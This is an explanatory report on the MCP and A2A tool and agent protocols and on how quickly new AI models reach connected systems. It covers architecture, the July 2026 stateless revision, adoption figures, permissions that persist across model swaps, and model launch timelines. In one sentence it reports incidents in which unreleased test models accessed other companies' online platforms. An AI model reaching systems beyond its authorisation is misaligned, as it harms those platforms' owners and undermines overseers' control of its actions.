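# Standard tool protocols and how fast new AI capability turns into action

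## What are the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, and what problem do they solve?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications, such as chatbots and coding programs, to outside software like calendars, databases, payment systems and code repositories. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a companion standard that lets one AI agent hand work to another. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google announced A2A in April 2025. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

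The two standards could affect how fast progress in AI changes the world. A better model changes little outside the company that trained it until someone connects it to systems in which it can act. If the connections already exist and any model can use them, a more capable model might start acting through them on the day it comes out. How far that is true depends on what the protocols standardise and what they leave to the people who run the applications.

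### How a model uses a tool

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot check a calendar or send an email. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model usually writes a list of steps and the user carries them out one by one, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. The model does not receive the result of each step, so it guesses at the missing information, and a wrong guess can waste hours of the user's time.

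A tool is a function that software offers to a model. Its description has three main parts: a name, an explanation in ordinary language, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs that the tool takes, with their types. An online shop might describe a refund tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a customer's order",
  "inputSchema": {
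    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The application that runs the model, called the host, gives the model this description together with the customer's message. Suppose the customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken. If the model picks the tool, it produces a structured request instead of a reply, containing the name `issue_refund`, an order number and the amount 40. The request is only text. The host reads it and passes it to the payment software, which moves the money. The host then adds the result to the model's input, and the model can write to the customer or request another tool. An agent is an AI model running in this loop, choosing tool calls and reading the results until it stops or someone stops it.

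Because the description is in ordinary language, a model can use a tool that was not in its training data. Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, traces this idea to Schema-Guided Dialogue, a framework that Google introduced in 2019. Earlier assistants worked from a fixed list of services, and to add a new one, such as restaurant booking, developers typically had to collect new labelled conversations and retrain the system. Google's researchers instead included each service's description in the model's input, using a dataset of more than 20,000 conversations across 20 domains. A single model could then handle services absent from its training data. MCP tool descriptions serve the same purpose for today's much more general models.

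Failed calls also return text. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, a booking tool rejects a departure date in the past and returns the current date with the error. The model can then correct the date and call the tool again without the user's help.

### The arithmetic of connectors

Developers already had models calling tools before MCP, but applications had no shared way to find out which tools a service offered and call them. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) identifies this as the obstacle, because every new data source needed its own custom implementation.

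If ten applications each need their own connector to each of 1,000 services, developers have to write 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each service implements the standard once, which makes 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 implementations. For N applications and M services, the count falls from N × M to N + M. The saving is small when the numbers are small, but it grows quickly. In Schlapbach's example, with three applications and three tools, the count goes from nine to six. Newcomers save the most, because an eleventh application needs only one implementation, instead of 1,000 connectors, to reach the same services as the other ten.

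The ten in this sum are applications, not models. The official Model Context Protocol introduction says the standard connects AI *applications* to external systems. The connection belongs to the chatbot or the coding program, so a new model inside one of the ten applications adds nothing to the 1,010. Popular accounts often don't distinguish applications from models. *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, from the Japanese trade publisher ITmedia, for instance, sets up the same multiplication with n models.

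The calculation is also idealised. Nobody wanted all 10,000 connectors, since a coding program has little use for a hotel-booking service, and some implementations take more effort than others. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announces the July 2026 revision, reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, meaning establishing who is calling and what that caller may do. A common message format only partly helps with this. The calculation therefore probably overstates how much labour MCP saves, though MCP does save some.

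### How MCP is built

MCP divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. The host runs the model, keeps the conversation, obtains the user's consent and enforces security rules. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to hosts, and it can run on the user's computer or on a remote machine. The host creates a client for each server it uses, and this small component communicates only with that server.

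The Model Context Protocol architecture keeps servers apart. Each server receives only the information it needs for its task and cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. For example, a calendar server receives no information that the user has just checked a bank balance unless the host passes that on. The model never exchanges messages with a server directly. The host sends it instructions and tool descriptions, and receives tool calls back, over a separate channel called the model interface.

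Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that the model can call. Resources are read-only data, such as the contents of a file or a log, each with its own address. Prompts are reusable templates, such as a standard procedure for troubleshooting. Many tools only read or analyse. Action tools matter most for effects in the world because they change something outside the model, such as an account balance.

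The client typically starts by sending a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools and their descriptions, and the host passes them to the model. When the model selects a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and inputs, and the server returns the result. The list can change over time and can depend on the credentials sent with the request, so an employee with read-only rights might receive a list without the refund tool. An agent's reach, meaning the real systems it can read or change, therefore depends on permissions as much as on connections.

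The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the host a good deal of discretion over human approval. Its tools are designed to be "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and call them without a person picking each one. The specification recommends that a human be able to refuse any call and that applications show confirmation prompts. But it uses the word "should", which in technical standards marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a host that lets a model issue refunds without asking anyone still complies with MCP.

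### How A2A is built

A tool does what the call specifies. Another agent decides for itself how to do the work, may need an hour for it, and may come back with a question halfway through. A2A provides for that kind of exchange. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces the protocol to four objects:

- An Agent Card is a file that an agent's operator publishes at a fixed address on its own internet domain. It states who the agent is, what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
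- A message carries text, files or structured data from one agent to the other.
- A task is a unit of work with its own identification number, status and history.
- An artifact is what the task produced.

To delegate, an agent fetches the other agent's card, checks the skills listed there and sends a message. The receiving agent may answer a simple request at once. For longer work it opens a task, whose status is first "submitted" and then "working". The task can pause when the receiving agent needs more input or authorization, and it ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected". Meanwhile, the delegating agent can check the status at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or provide an address where the receiving agent can send notifications.

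The delegating agent cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Google's *how a2a is building a world of collaborative agents* describes a researcher working in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, who hands a protein sequence to Foldrun, a separate agent that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Foldrun picks one of three prediction models to suit the molecule, adjusts its settings according to how confident the predictions are, and returns the result. Gemini CLI doesn't need to know about the choice of model or the settings. Ghumare notes that the two protocols can also be used together, since an agent that accepts a task over A2A will often call MCP servers to carry it out.

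This secrecy lets rival companies' agents work together, since neither side has to reveal how its product works. But the side that delegates cannot inspect how the work was done. Version 1.0 of A2A added signed Agent Cards, which let an agent verify cryptographically whose card it is reading, but not the quality of the other agent's work.

### From two companies to one foundation

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which published it on 25 November 2024 with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems. According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), they had in mind a single AI application communicating with a server program on the same machine, where a lasting connection between the two made sense.

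Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August. In December 2025 Anthropic also gave up sole control of MCP by donating it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, whose members included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A2A reached its first stable version, 1.0, on 12 March 2026. On 17 August 2026 it moved to the same foundation as MCP, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Companies with competing models therefore share the standards that connect those models to other software, and a service that implements MCP does not have to depend on one company's models.

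The largest technical change came on 28 July 2026, when MCP became stateless. Until then, the client and server began by agreeing on the protocol version and the features each supported, and a remote server could issue a session number for the client to repeat in every later message. A company that used sessions and ran one service on twenty machines had to route each client back to the machine that held its session, or share session data across all twenty. Under the new version, every request carries its own version number, client identity and list of features, so any of the twenty machines can answer it. If a job requires information to carry over between requests, the server returns an explicit label for it. A shopping server, for example, returns a basket number, and the model includes that number when it adds an item.

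The same revision let stateless servers pause a call to ask the user a question. Supabase, a database company, wants this so that its tools can ask for confirmation before running a query that deletes data. The revision also broke some existing software. To make later changes less disruptive, the maintainers promised to keep features working for at least twelve months after marking them for removal.

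Models can also use tools without MCP. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, the independent developer Willison (2026) recalls a huge spike of interest in MCP through much of 2025, which faded when developers noticed that an agent with a command line and internet access could do most of the same things more flexibly. Willison came back to MCP because open command-line access is risky and needs a strong model, while MCP tools are easier to audit and simple enough for small models on a laptop. He also found the stateless version much easier to implement, and built three programs on it within the week. His account suggests that counts of MCP servers or calls only partly measure what agents can reach.

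Autumn 2026 brought additions but no further overhaul. On 10 November, *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026) presented early work on an extension for moving files between clients and tools. The Linux Foundation also took in Agent Name Service, a standard that ties each agent to an internet domain owned by its operator. A service can use it to check who is behind a request, but still has to decide what the agent may do, as It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* points out. For MCP's second anniversary, *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported that more than 2,500 people had contributed to the project.

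### How widely people use them

The best-known figures for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are download counts. In July 2026, its maintainers reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software development kits, the code libraries developers use to build hosts and servers. The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed one billion total downloads.

The download figures show that a great many software projects include MCP, but not how much agents use it. Systems that automatically build and test programs may download the same library on every run, and a developer may try it for an afternoon and then forget it, so the figures can overstate use. They can also understate it, because a single installed copy can handle millions of tool calls.

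Figures on actual calls are scarcer. *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート、エンジニアに問われる“5つの領域* (2026), published by ITmedia in October, reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, nearly doubling every month on average. It gives no absolute number, though, and such growth is easiest from a small base. Resend, an email delivery service, handled more than a million MCP calls in one month. Pinterest staff use MCP tools about 66,000 times a month, which the company estimates saves some 7,000 working hours, or a little over six minutes per use. These figures show that MCP is in real use, but they come from companies with good news to share.

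The published numbers for A2A are mostly counts of supporters. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 supporting organisations on 9 April 2026, up from just over 50 a year earlier. It also reported 22,000 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. A week later Google wrote of "over 100" supporting technology companies, possibly because it defined supporters differently. An organisation can also support a standard without ever running it, and the Linux Foundation announcement doesn't include a count of tasks that agents have delegated.

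Huawei, however, has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and the agents inside individual apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone assistants in the same way, so that users can start a message or call through the assistant. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all built A2A into their cloud platforms. On this evidence, MCP is in heavy daily use and growing fast, while A2A has wide backing, but outsiders cannot yet judge how much it is used.

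### Five stages between a better model and its effects

A capability jump is a marked increase in the tasks a new model can complete compared with the previous one. The lag is the time between such a jump and its effects in the world. We can divide this lag into five stages. For example, a retailer's customer-service application might run on a model that answers questions about orders but handles disputed refunds badly. A laboratory then trains a model that can handle them well.

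*Release* is the time until the retailer's application can run the new model, which depends on when the laboratory offers it and to whom. *Connection* is linking the application to the systems the task requires, here the order records and the payment system. *Permission* is deciding what the model may do in those systems, for instance that it may refund up to $50 by itself but needs a manager's approval above that. *Testing* is checking whether the model does the job well enough, perhaps by running it on last year's disputes and comparing its decisions with the staff's. *Reorganisation* is changing the surrounding work, including who hears appeals, what the refund team does now, and how the accounts department checks the totals.

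This is a working division, since the stages overlap and their order varies. A cautious retailer tests before it grants any permission, a careless one hardly tests at all, and some firms start to reorganise before the model is released. The division is useful because it separates delays with different causes. MCP and A2A mainly affect the connection stage. If the retailer linked its payment system last year, that stage may already be complete when the new model arrives, but a manager still has to decide whether $50 is the right limit.

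## What happens when a new model is put behind tools that are already connected?

A host that is connected to a calendar and a mailbox keeps both connections when its operator changes the model.

### One request through two servers

Suppose an office assistant is connected to a calendar server and a mail server. A user, Marta, types, "Find a free hour on Thursday and email the invitation to Priya." The host has already sent `tools/list` to both servers. The calendar server returned the tool `find_free_time`, and the mail server returned `send_email`.

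The host sends the model Marta's request, today's date and the two tool descriptions. The model cannot see the calendar, so it returns a tool call:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_1",
  "name": "find_free_time",
  "input": { "date": "2026-10-15", "minutes": 60 }
}
```

The host checks which server offers that tool and writes a new message to it in the MCP format:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
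Authorization: Bearer <calendar access token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: find_free_time

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_free_time",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-10-15", "minutes": 60 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
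        "name": "office-assistant",
        "version": "3.2"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The lines at the top are headers, which network equipment can use to route the request without reading the rest. The access token is a string showing that Marta has let this application use her calendar. The host copied the date and length in `arguments` from the model's tool call. The `_meta` part gives the protocol version, the application that sent the message, and the optional features that the application supports (here none).

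The calendar server replies with the same `id`, so that the host can match the answer to the question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Free from 14:00 to 15:00" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The host adds this text to the model's input as the result of `call_1`. The model then outputs a call to `send_email` with Priya's address and an invitation for 14:00. If Marta has asked to approve outgoing mail, the host shows her the draft and waits for her approval. The host then sends a second `tools/call` to the mail server with a different token, because an MCP server may accept only tokens issued for it. If the mail server needs more information from Marta, such as which of Priya's two addresses to use, it can return `input_required` instead of `complete`, and the host repeats the call with her answer.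 Once the mail server confirms, the model outputs a message to Marta saying that the invitation has been sent.

### Replacing the model

Now suppose the laboratory releases a stronger model. In the simplest case, the operator of the assistant edits one line of the host's settings:

```diff
- "model": "example-model-4"
+ "model": "example-model-5"
```

The host sends Marta's next request to the new model with the same two tool descriptions. It may not have to contact the servers first, because the July 2026 revision of MCP has each server state how long a host may reuse its tool list. When the new model picks `find_free_time`, the host builds the same kind of message as before, with the same token.

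| Part | Where it is kept | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Host's settings | New |
| Calendar and mail servers | The services' machines, or Marta's computer | Unchanged |
| Tool descriptions | Servers, often with a copy in the host | Unchanged |
| Access tokens | Host | Unchanged |
| Approval settings | Host | Unchanged, unless the host resets them |
| Format of messages to the model | Host | Usually unchanged within one laboratory's range, different for another laboratory's model |
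| Choice and content of tool calls | The model's output | Can differ from the first request |

The last row is where a capability jump shows. The old model might have taken the first free hour in the calendar. The new one might notice, earlier in the conversation, that Priya works only in the mornings, and look for an hour before noon. It uses the same tool and the same permission to do a better job. (A new model can also do worse with prompts that a developer wrote for its predecessor, so the edit to the settings is no guarantee of an improvement.)

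A host can change models halfway through a task. If it does so after the calendar server has replied, the new model receives the conversation so far, including the free hour, and can write the email. This also works for a longer job, such as a purchase with a basket number, because the host passes on the text containing the number. The host must first finish any open tool call, or at least translate it, since each call in a model's input should have a result.

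### The two interfaces

Only the host connects the model interface to MCP, so when the operator replaces the model, the servers receive the same kind of message as before.

AI Engineer's *model context protocol*, a reference chapter for developers, treats the two as different interfaces and leaves the translation between them to the host. In its example, an adapter for LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, loads tools from MCP servers and passes them to an agent whose model the developer has chosen separately. MCP doesn't require a model. An ordinary script could call `find_free_time` every morning, and the calendar server would treat it like any other client. The Model Context Protocol documentation likewise lets each application decide how to use language models.

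This separation comes from the way developers build hosts and does not require MCP. If the assistant's developers had written their own calendar connector, without any standard, they could still have replaced the model and kept the connector. With MCP, the calendar server also works in other companies' hosts, so any given host is likely to have far more tools in place when a new model comes out.

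Model interfaces are much less standardised than MCP because each large laboratory defines its own. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), a part of the specification that had to work with several of them, lists some of the differences. For example, OpenAI's interface labels tool results with a role called "tool", while Google's Gemini uses one called "function". OpenAI lets developers turn off parallel tool calls, in which a model requests several tools at once. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, have different valid ranges, and some models don't accept all of them. But the interfaces agree on the main points. They all take a list of tools with names, descriptions and input schemas, and they all return structured calls. Claude, OpenAI's models and Gemini can also all make several calls in parallel.

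How much work it takes to replace a model depends on where the new one comes from. Switching to the same laboratory's next model may take a single edit. Switching to a competitor's usually also takes an account with that company, a new access key and code that translates between the formats. Libraries that do the translation are easy to find, and some suppliers accept requests in OpenAI's format to make switching easier. The calendar server doesn't need to change in either case.

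### What a tool server can tell about the model

The request to the calendar server includes the application's name and version, `office-assistant` 3.2, but doesn't identify the model. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), which defines the fields that all messages share, reserves nine names for information about a message, and none of them is for the model. They cover the protocol version, the client's name and version, the features it supports, progress reports, logging, subscriptions and tracing a request across several systems.

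Even the application's name is weak evidence. The client should send it but does not have to, and the protocol does not verify it. Under the specification, the name is meant for display, logging and debugging, and servers should not rely on it for security decisions or change their behaviour because of it. A host could also send its model's name, either in a separate field or in the free-text description that the Model Context Protocol kit for TypeScript allows a client to add, but the server would still have to trust that the name was correct.

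One feature, called sampling, does have a standard place for a model's name. Sampling reverses the usual roles: a server requests text from the host's model. A mail server, for example, might request a one-line summary of a long thread. The host returns the text with the name of the model that produced it, such as `claude-3-sonnet-20240307`. The server can rate the importance of cost, speed and intelligence from 0 to 1 and suggest models by name, but the host chooses which one to use. It may substitute a comparable Gemini model for a Claude one, and the model that writes the summary may differ from the one making the tool calls. The maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, so it still works but new software should not adopt it.

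There are good reasons not to identify the model in MCP messages. If servers behaved differently for each model, developers would have to test every server with every model, which would bring back much of the pairwise work that MCP was meant to eliminate. Leaving out the model's identity also makes it harder for a service to favour one laboratory's models over another's.

The drawback is that a service cannot use standard MCP messages to set rules for particular models. A mail company might want to let well-tested models send messages unsupervised and hold back mail from all others, but it has no reliable way of telling them apart. It also cannot easily explain a change in its traffic. If calls to `send_email` double in a week, the cause might be a new model, a new version of the host or more users. Anthropic gives developers who list their servers in Claude's directory a dashboard of adoption,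 errors and response times. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers can use it to break down usage by product. A breakdown by Claude product would still combine any models that the product offers.

### What another agent can tell

A2A reveals just as little about the model behind an agent. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a field-by-field reference for version 1.0, lists what an Agent Card can contain: the agent's name, description and version, the organisation behind it, its addresses, its login requirements, the kinds of input and output it handles, its skills, and optional extras such as an icon and signatures. The card has no field for the model. A logged-in agent can request an extended card, but that card has the same fields.

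This is by design, since A2A keeps an agent's inner workings hidden. The card's version number doesn't necessarily show that the model has changed, because it is the version of the agent, and an operator who replaces the model can leave it at 1.0.0. A signature doesn't help either, because it only authenticates the card's contents, which may not have changed.

Skills are a partial exception, because they affect how quickly a better model gets new kinds of work. Google Cloud's reference describes a skill as something the agent is likely to succeed at, and Ghumare points out that other agents read the list of skills when they decide where to send a task. Suppose a travel agent's card offers only flight bookings, and its operator installs a model that can also handle visa applications. The agent will probably book flights better from the first day, but under A2A other agents have no reason to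 send it visa applications until the operator edits the card. With MCP, the new model sees the tools and can try new uses for them straight away, without anyone advertising the new ability.

### Permissions that outlast the model

Marta probably gave the assistant access to her calendar months ago. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how this works for servers reached over the internet. When the assistant first contacted the calendar server without a token, the server refused the request and directed the assistant to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The assistant opened a page in Marta's browser, where she approved the access. The authorization server gave the assistant a token with certain scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read` for reading files or `files:write` for changing them.

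Marta's consent covers an application, a service and a set of scopes, but does not specify a model. Under the rules, the host needs fresh authorization if its token is missing, invalid or expired, or if the token lacks a scope that the current operation needs. Replacing the model causes neither problem, so the host sends the same token as before and the server accepts it.

Marta may not be asked to approve access again even when the access token expires, because the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the host obtain a new access token without asking her. Tokens also expire on a set date, so one might expire a week before a large capability jump or a year after it.

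Permissions also tend to accumulate. An application that needs an additional scope should request its earlier scopes again at the same time, so that it doesn't lose them. The Agentic AI Foundation connects this rule to agents that need more privileges partway through long tasks. If Marta let the assistant read her calendar in January and change it in June, a model added in October can do both from the start, even though she never considered whether that model should have both permissions.

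These rules do not cover every connection. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server running on Marta's own computer normally takes its credentials from the computer's settings. Those credentials also stay in place when the model changes.

A host could go beyond what MCP requires by clearing every "always allow" setting when it switches models and asking Marta to confirm each one again. Anthropic's account of connections in Claude instead describes a way to ask users fewer questions. Under what it calls enterprise-managed authorization, an administrator approves a connection once for the whole organisation. Employees inherit access through the groups they already belong to, and the connection is ready when they first log in. The account ties access to a person's place in the organisation and describes no new consent when the model changes. Other hosts may handle this differently, since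 the standard leaves this product design decision open.

How much this matters depends on why somebody granted the permission. If Marta only wanted to decide which company's software could open her calendar, her decision still holds whichever model the software uses. If she allowed unsupervised email because the old model could do little more than fill in an invitation, that reason no longer applies. A stronger model might use the same permission to carry on a long negotiation with a supplier. It may well make fewer mistakes than the old model, but its mistakes could be larger. The retailer with the $50 refund limit has the same problem, because the manager chose that limit after watching the old model and it now applies to the new one.

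The new model also inherits the old model's limits. Even a much more capable model receives only read-only tools if the access token is read-only. On the first day it has exactly the same access as the old model, and a person has to decide to widen it, which can be slow. This is perhaps the setup's most useful safety property, provided that the original permissions were narrow.

### How long the first connection took

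Google Calendar shows how much a standard can shorten the wait for a new connection. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared in December 2024, within weeks of MCP's release. Anthropic built calendar tools into Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT in August. Someone willing to install the unofficial server could therefore have an AI application read their calendar about four months before Claude had this built in, and about eight months before ChatGPT did.

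Those four to eight months are a rough estimate of the connection delay, and may overstate it, because the companies had to build something for ordinary customers and may have had other priorities. The unofficial server only had to work for people who could install a program and set up their own Google credentials. Most people waited until 2025. But the volunteer didn't need an agreement with Anthropic or a new product from Google, which already let outside developers write software for Calendar. Without a shared standard, a volunteer could have written a connector for an open-source application, but not easily for a commercial chatbot.

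The time saving also extends to later models. Each of these dates is for a first connection, and a connected host does not have to wait again when its next model arrives. Later models had access to the calendar on the day they were released.

### The cost of keeping connections alive

A change to MCP itself can still break a connection. In July 2026, a new version of MCP dropped sessions, so a server that used a session number to look up a user's data could no longer do so under that version. Jaiswal advises developers to find everything in their servers that relies on sessions.

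The Model Context Protocol changelog lists many smaller breaking changes. The revision renumbers some error codes, removes several message types, and changes how a server requests information from the user during a call. Clients can also no longer resume a reply after the network connection fails, so they must send the request again under a new number. Repeating a calendar lookup is harmless, but repeating `send_email` could send Priya two invitations unless the mail server checks for duplicates.

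Developers can ease the transition by supporting both the old and new versions. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a server that receives a request in an unsupported version to return an error listing the versions it supports, and the host can try again with one of those. By default, the Model Context Protocol kit for TypeScript lets a single server address answer both old and new clients. An old session-based server therefore fails only with hosts that have dropped the old version. Hosts did not all adopt the new version at once. On the day of the release, Anthropic was still rolling out support across its Claude products.

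The promise of at least twelve months' notice would not have spared developers this work, because it applies only to features marked as deprecated, such as sampling, which cannot be removed before 28 July 2027. The maintainers removed sessions from the new version in one step, about two months after publishing a release candidate in May. The promise makes another such removal less likely.

A shared standard concentrates this sort of work. In the earlier example of ten applications and 1,000 services, a service that changes its own custom interface breaks at most ten connectors. A breaking change to the standard requires up to 1,010 updates at roughly the same time. Many of these involve installing a newer version of a software kit, and the total is still far below the 10,000 connectors needed without a standard. But some of the work falls on people who wrote a server as a weekend project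 and have since stopped working on it.

A2A has gone through the same thing on a smaller scale. Ghumare writes that almost every guide from 2025, including his own, is now wrong in its details. The Agent Card file has a new name, and the card now lists several addresses instead of one. A client that doesn't state its version is treated as using the old version 0.3, so an agent that supports only 1.0 rejects it. The agent's operator can fix this by listing an address for each version on the card.

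## How soon does a new model reach the applications that hold the connections?

In 2026, new models from the large laboratories often reached the main coding programs and cloud platforms within hours or days of launch. But the release stage begins earlier, when a laboratory has a working model it has not yet announced, and outsiders seldom learn how long that period lasts.

The laboratory can already use the model during that time. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, says that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Unreleased models can also affect people outside the laboratory. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a series of earlier security incidents in which test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models accessed other companies' online platforms. A laboratory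 can use a model in its own hosts before release, so launch dates measure the delay only for everyone else.

### Two launches by date

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

| Model | Date | Days after launch | Where customers could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 0 | Selected organisations; Microsoft Foundry (limited access); the coding agent Devin |
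| GPT-6 Astra | 4 September | 1 | GitHub Copilot; ChatGPT Business and Pro |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 September | 5 | Amazon Bedrock |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 0 | ChatGPT Work and Codex on paid plans; OpenAI's model interface; GitHub Copilot |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 20 November | 3 | Microsoft Copilot |

In September OpenAI gave customers access to GPT-6 Astra in groups. The first group was a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Microsoft offered Astra the same day in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, but only through a Limited Access Program. *GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), a post on futurework.blog, reports that the blogger checked Foundry immediately but didn't have access yet.

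A day after the launch, GitHub (2026) added Astra to Copilot, a coding assistant that can act as an MCP host. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business customers and Pro subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month, began to receive Astra that day, before Plus subscribers, who pay $20. Amazon's cloud platform made the model generally available on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

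The November launch was much closer to simultaneous. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on the first day, as could developers through OpenAI's model interface. GitHub's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) lists ten places where GitHub Copilot users could select the models that day, from desktop coding programs to a phone app. Microsoft Copilot, the assistant in Word and other office programs, followed three days later. According to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026), a component called Work IQ supplies both models with the user's own files, so they could work with those files as soon as they arrived.

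Some hosts are this fast because they start testing before launch day. GitHub's November notice includes results from early testing, in which GPT-6.2 Sol found nearly twice as many real problems in code as GPT-6.1 Sol. The company behind Devin already had results from its own benchmark when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. For hosts with early access, the testing stage therefore begins before the release stage ends.

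Little of the wait had technical causes. A cloud company needs enough machines to run the model, and GitHub releases new models to its users gradually. These steps probably explain a delay of hours or a few days. OpenAI chose to give selected organisations access before businesses, and businesses access before $20 subscribers, although limited computing capacity may have influenced the order.

These hosts may also be faster than most. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells access to OpenAI's models, so it has good reason to add new ones early. Neowin's *Microsoft's GitHub Copilot adds OpenAI's top language model hours after launch* reports the same speed for GPT-5.4. A small company that runs its own host may take far longer to edit the line that names the model.

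### New models by default

A new model in a menu has no effect until someone selects it. During 2026, GitHub removed several of the steps between a model's launch and its selection.

In January, when GitHub (2026) added the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex to Copilot, a company's administrator had to enable it before any employee could select it. In February, individual users no longer had to change any settings to use a model, according to GitHub's *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (2026). In July, GitHub announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) that new models would also be on for companies unless an administrator turned them off, and gave administrators 28 days to object.

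GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) scheduled enforcement of the change for 26 August to 1 September. GPT-6 Astra reached Copilot three days later. If a company's administrator had done nothing all year, its employees could select Astra, which the January rule would have prevented. GitHub is considering whether to make each company state its policy explicitly, so that new models are no longer allowed just because an administrator has done nothing.

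A host can also choose the model for the user. Copilot has an automatic mode that does this, and GitHub's *Enterprises can default to auto model selection* (2026) describes how a company can make it the default for new conversations. Users can still pick another model, but those who don't may get a new model without noticing.

Developers who build their own hosts can get some updates automatically, depending on which model name they use. TestingCatalog lists five names under which developers could request GPT-5.2 at its launch in December 2025, including `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` and `gpt-5.2-chat-latest`. By convention, a dated name always refers to the same version, while a "latest" name moves to a newer version when the laboratory issues one, so a host that uses it gets the update without an edit. But because the name still contains "5.2", it should cover only revisions of GPT-5.2, and the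 developer has to change it to reach GPT-6. "Latest" names of this kind therefore spread small improvements more than capability jumps.

Retiring a model limits how long a host can put off a change, but it doesn't necessarily bring the host up to the newest model. On 1 May, GitHub announced in *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex* (2026) that it would remove both models from Copilot on 1 June. GPT-5.2-Codex had been there since 14 January, so it would be available for at most about four and a half months. GitHub suggested GPT-5.3-Codex as its replacement and warned administrators that they might have to enable an alternative themselves.

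### What keeps an older model in place

Developers often have good reasons to stay with a specific dated version, a practice called pinning. A company that has checked a model's refund decisions against last year's disputes knows how that version behaves, and an automatic update would make those checks out of date. The developer chooses this delay and can end it at any time.

The same application can have a day-old model in its menu and a much older one as its default. VibecodedThis reports in *GPT-5.3-Codex Is Now the Default Model for GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise* that on 17 May 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex replaced GPT-4.1 as the default for all companies using Copilot, with no action by administrators. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so the old default was more than a year old. To give companies stability, GitHub guarantees that the new default will remain available until February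 2027. By November 2026, Copilot also offered models from the GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 generations.

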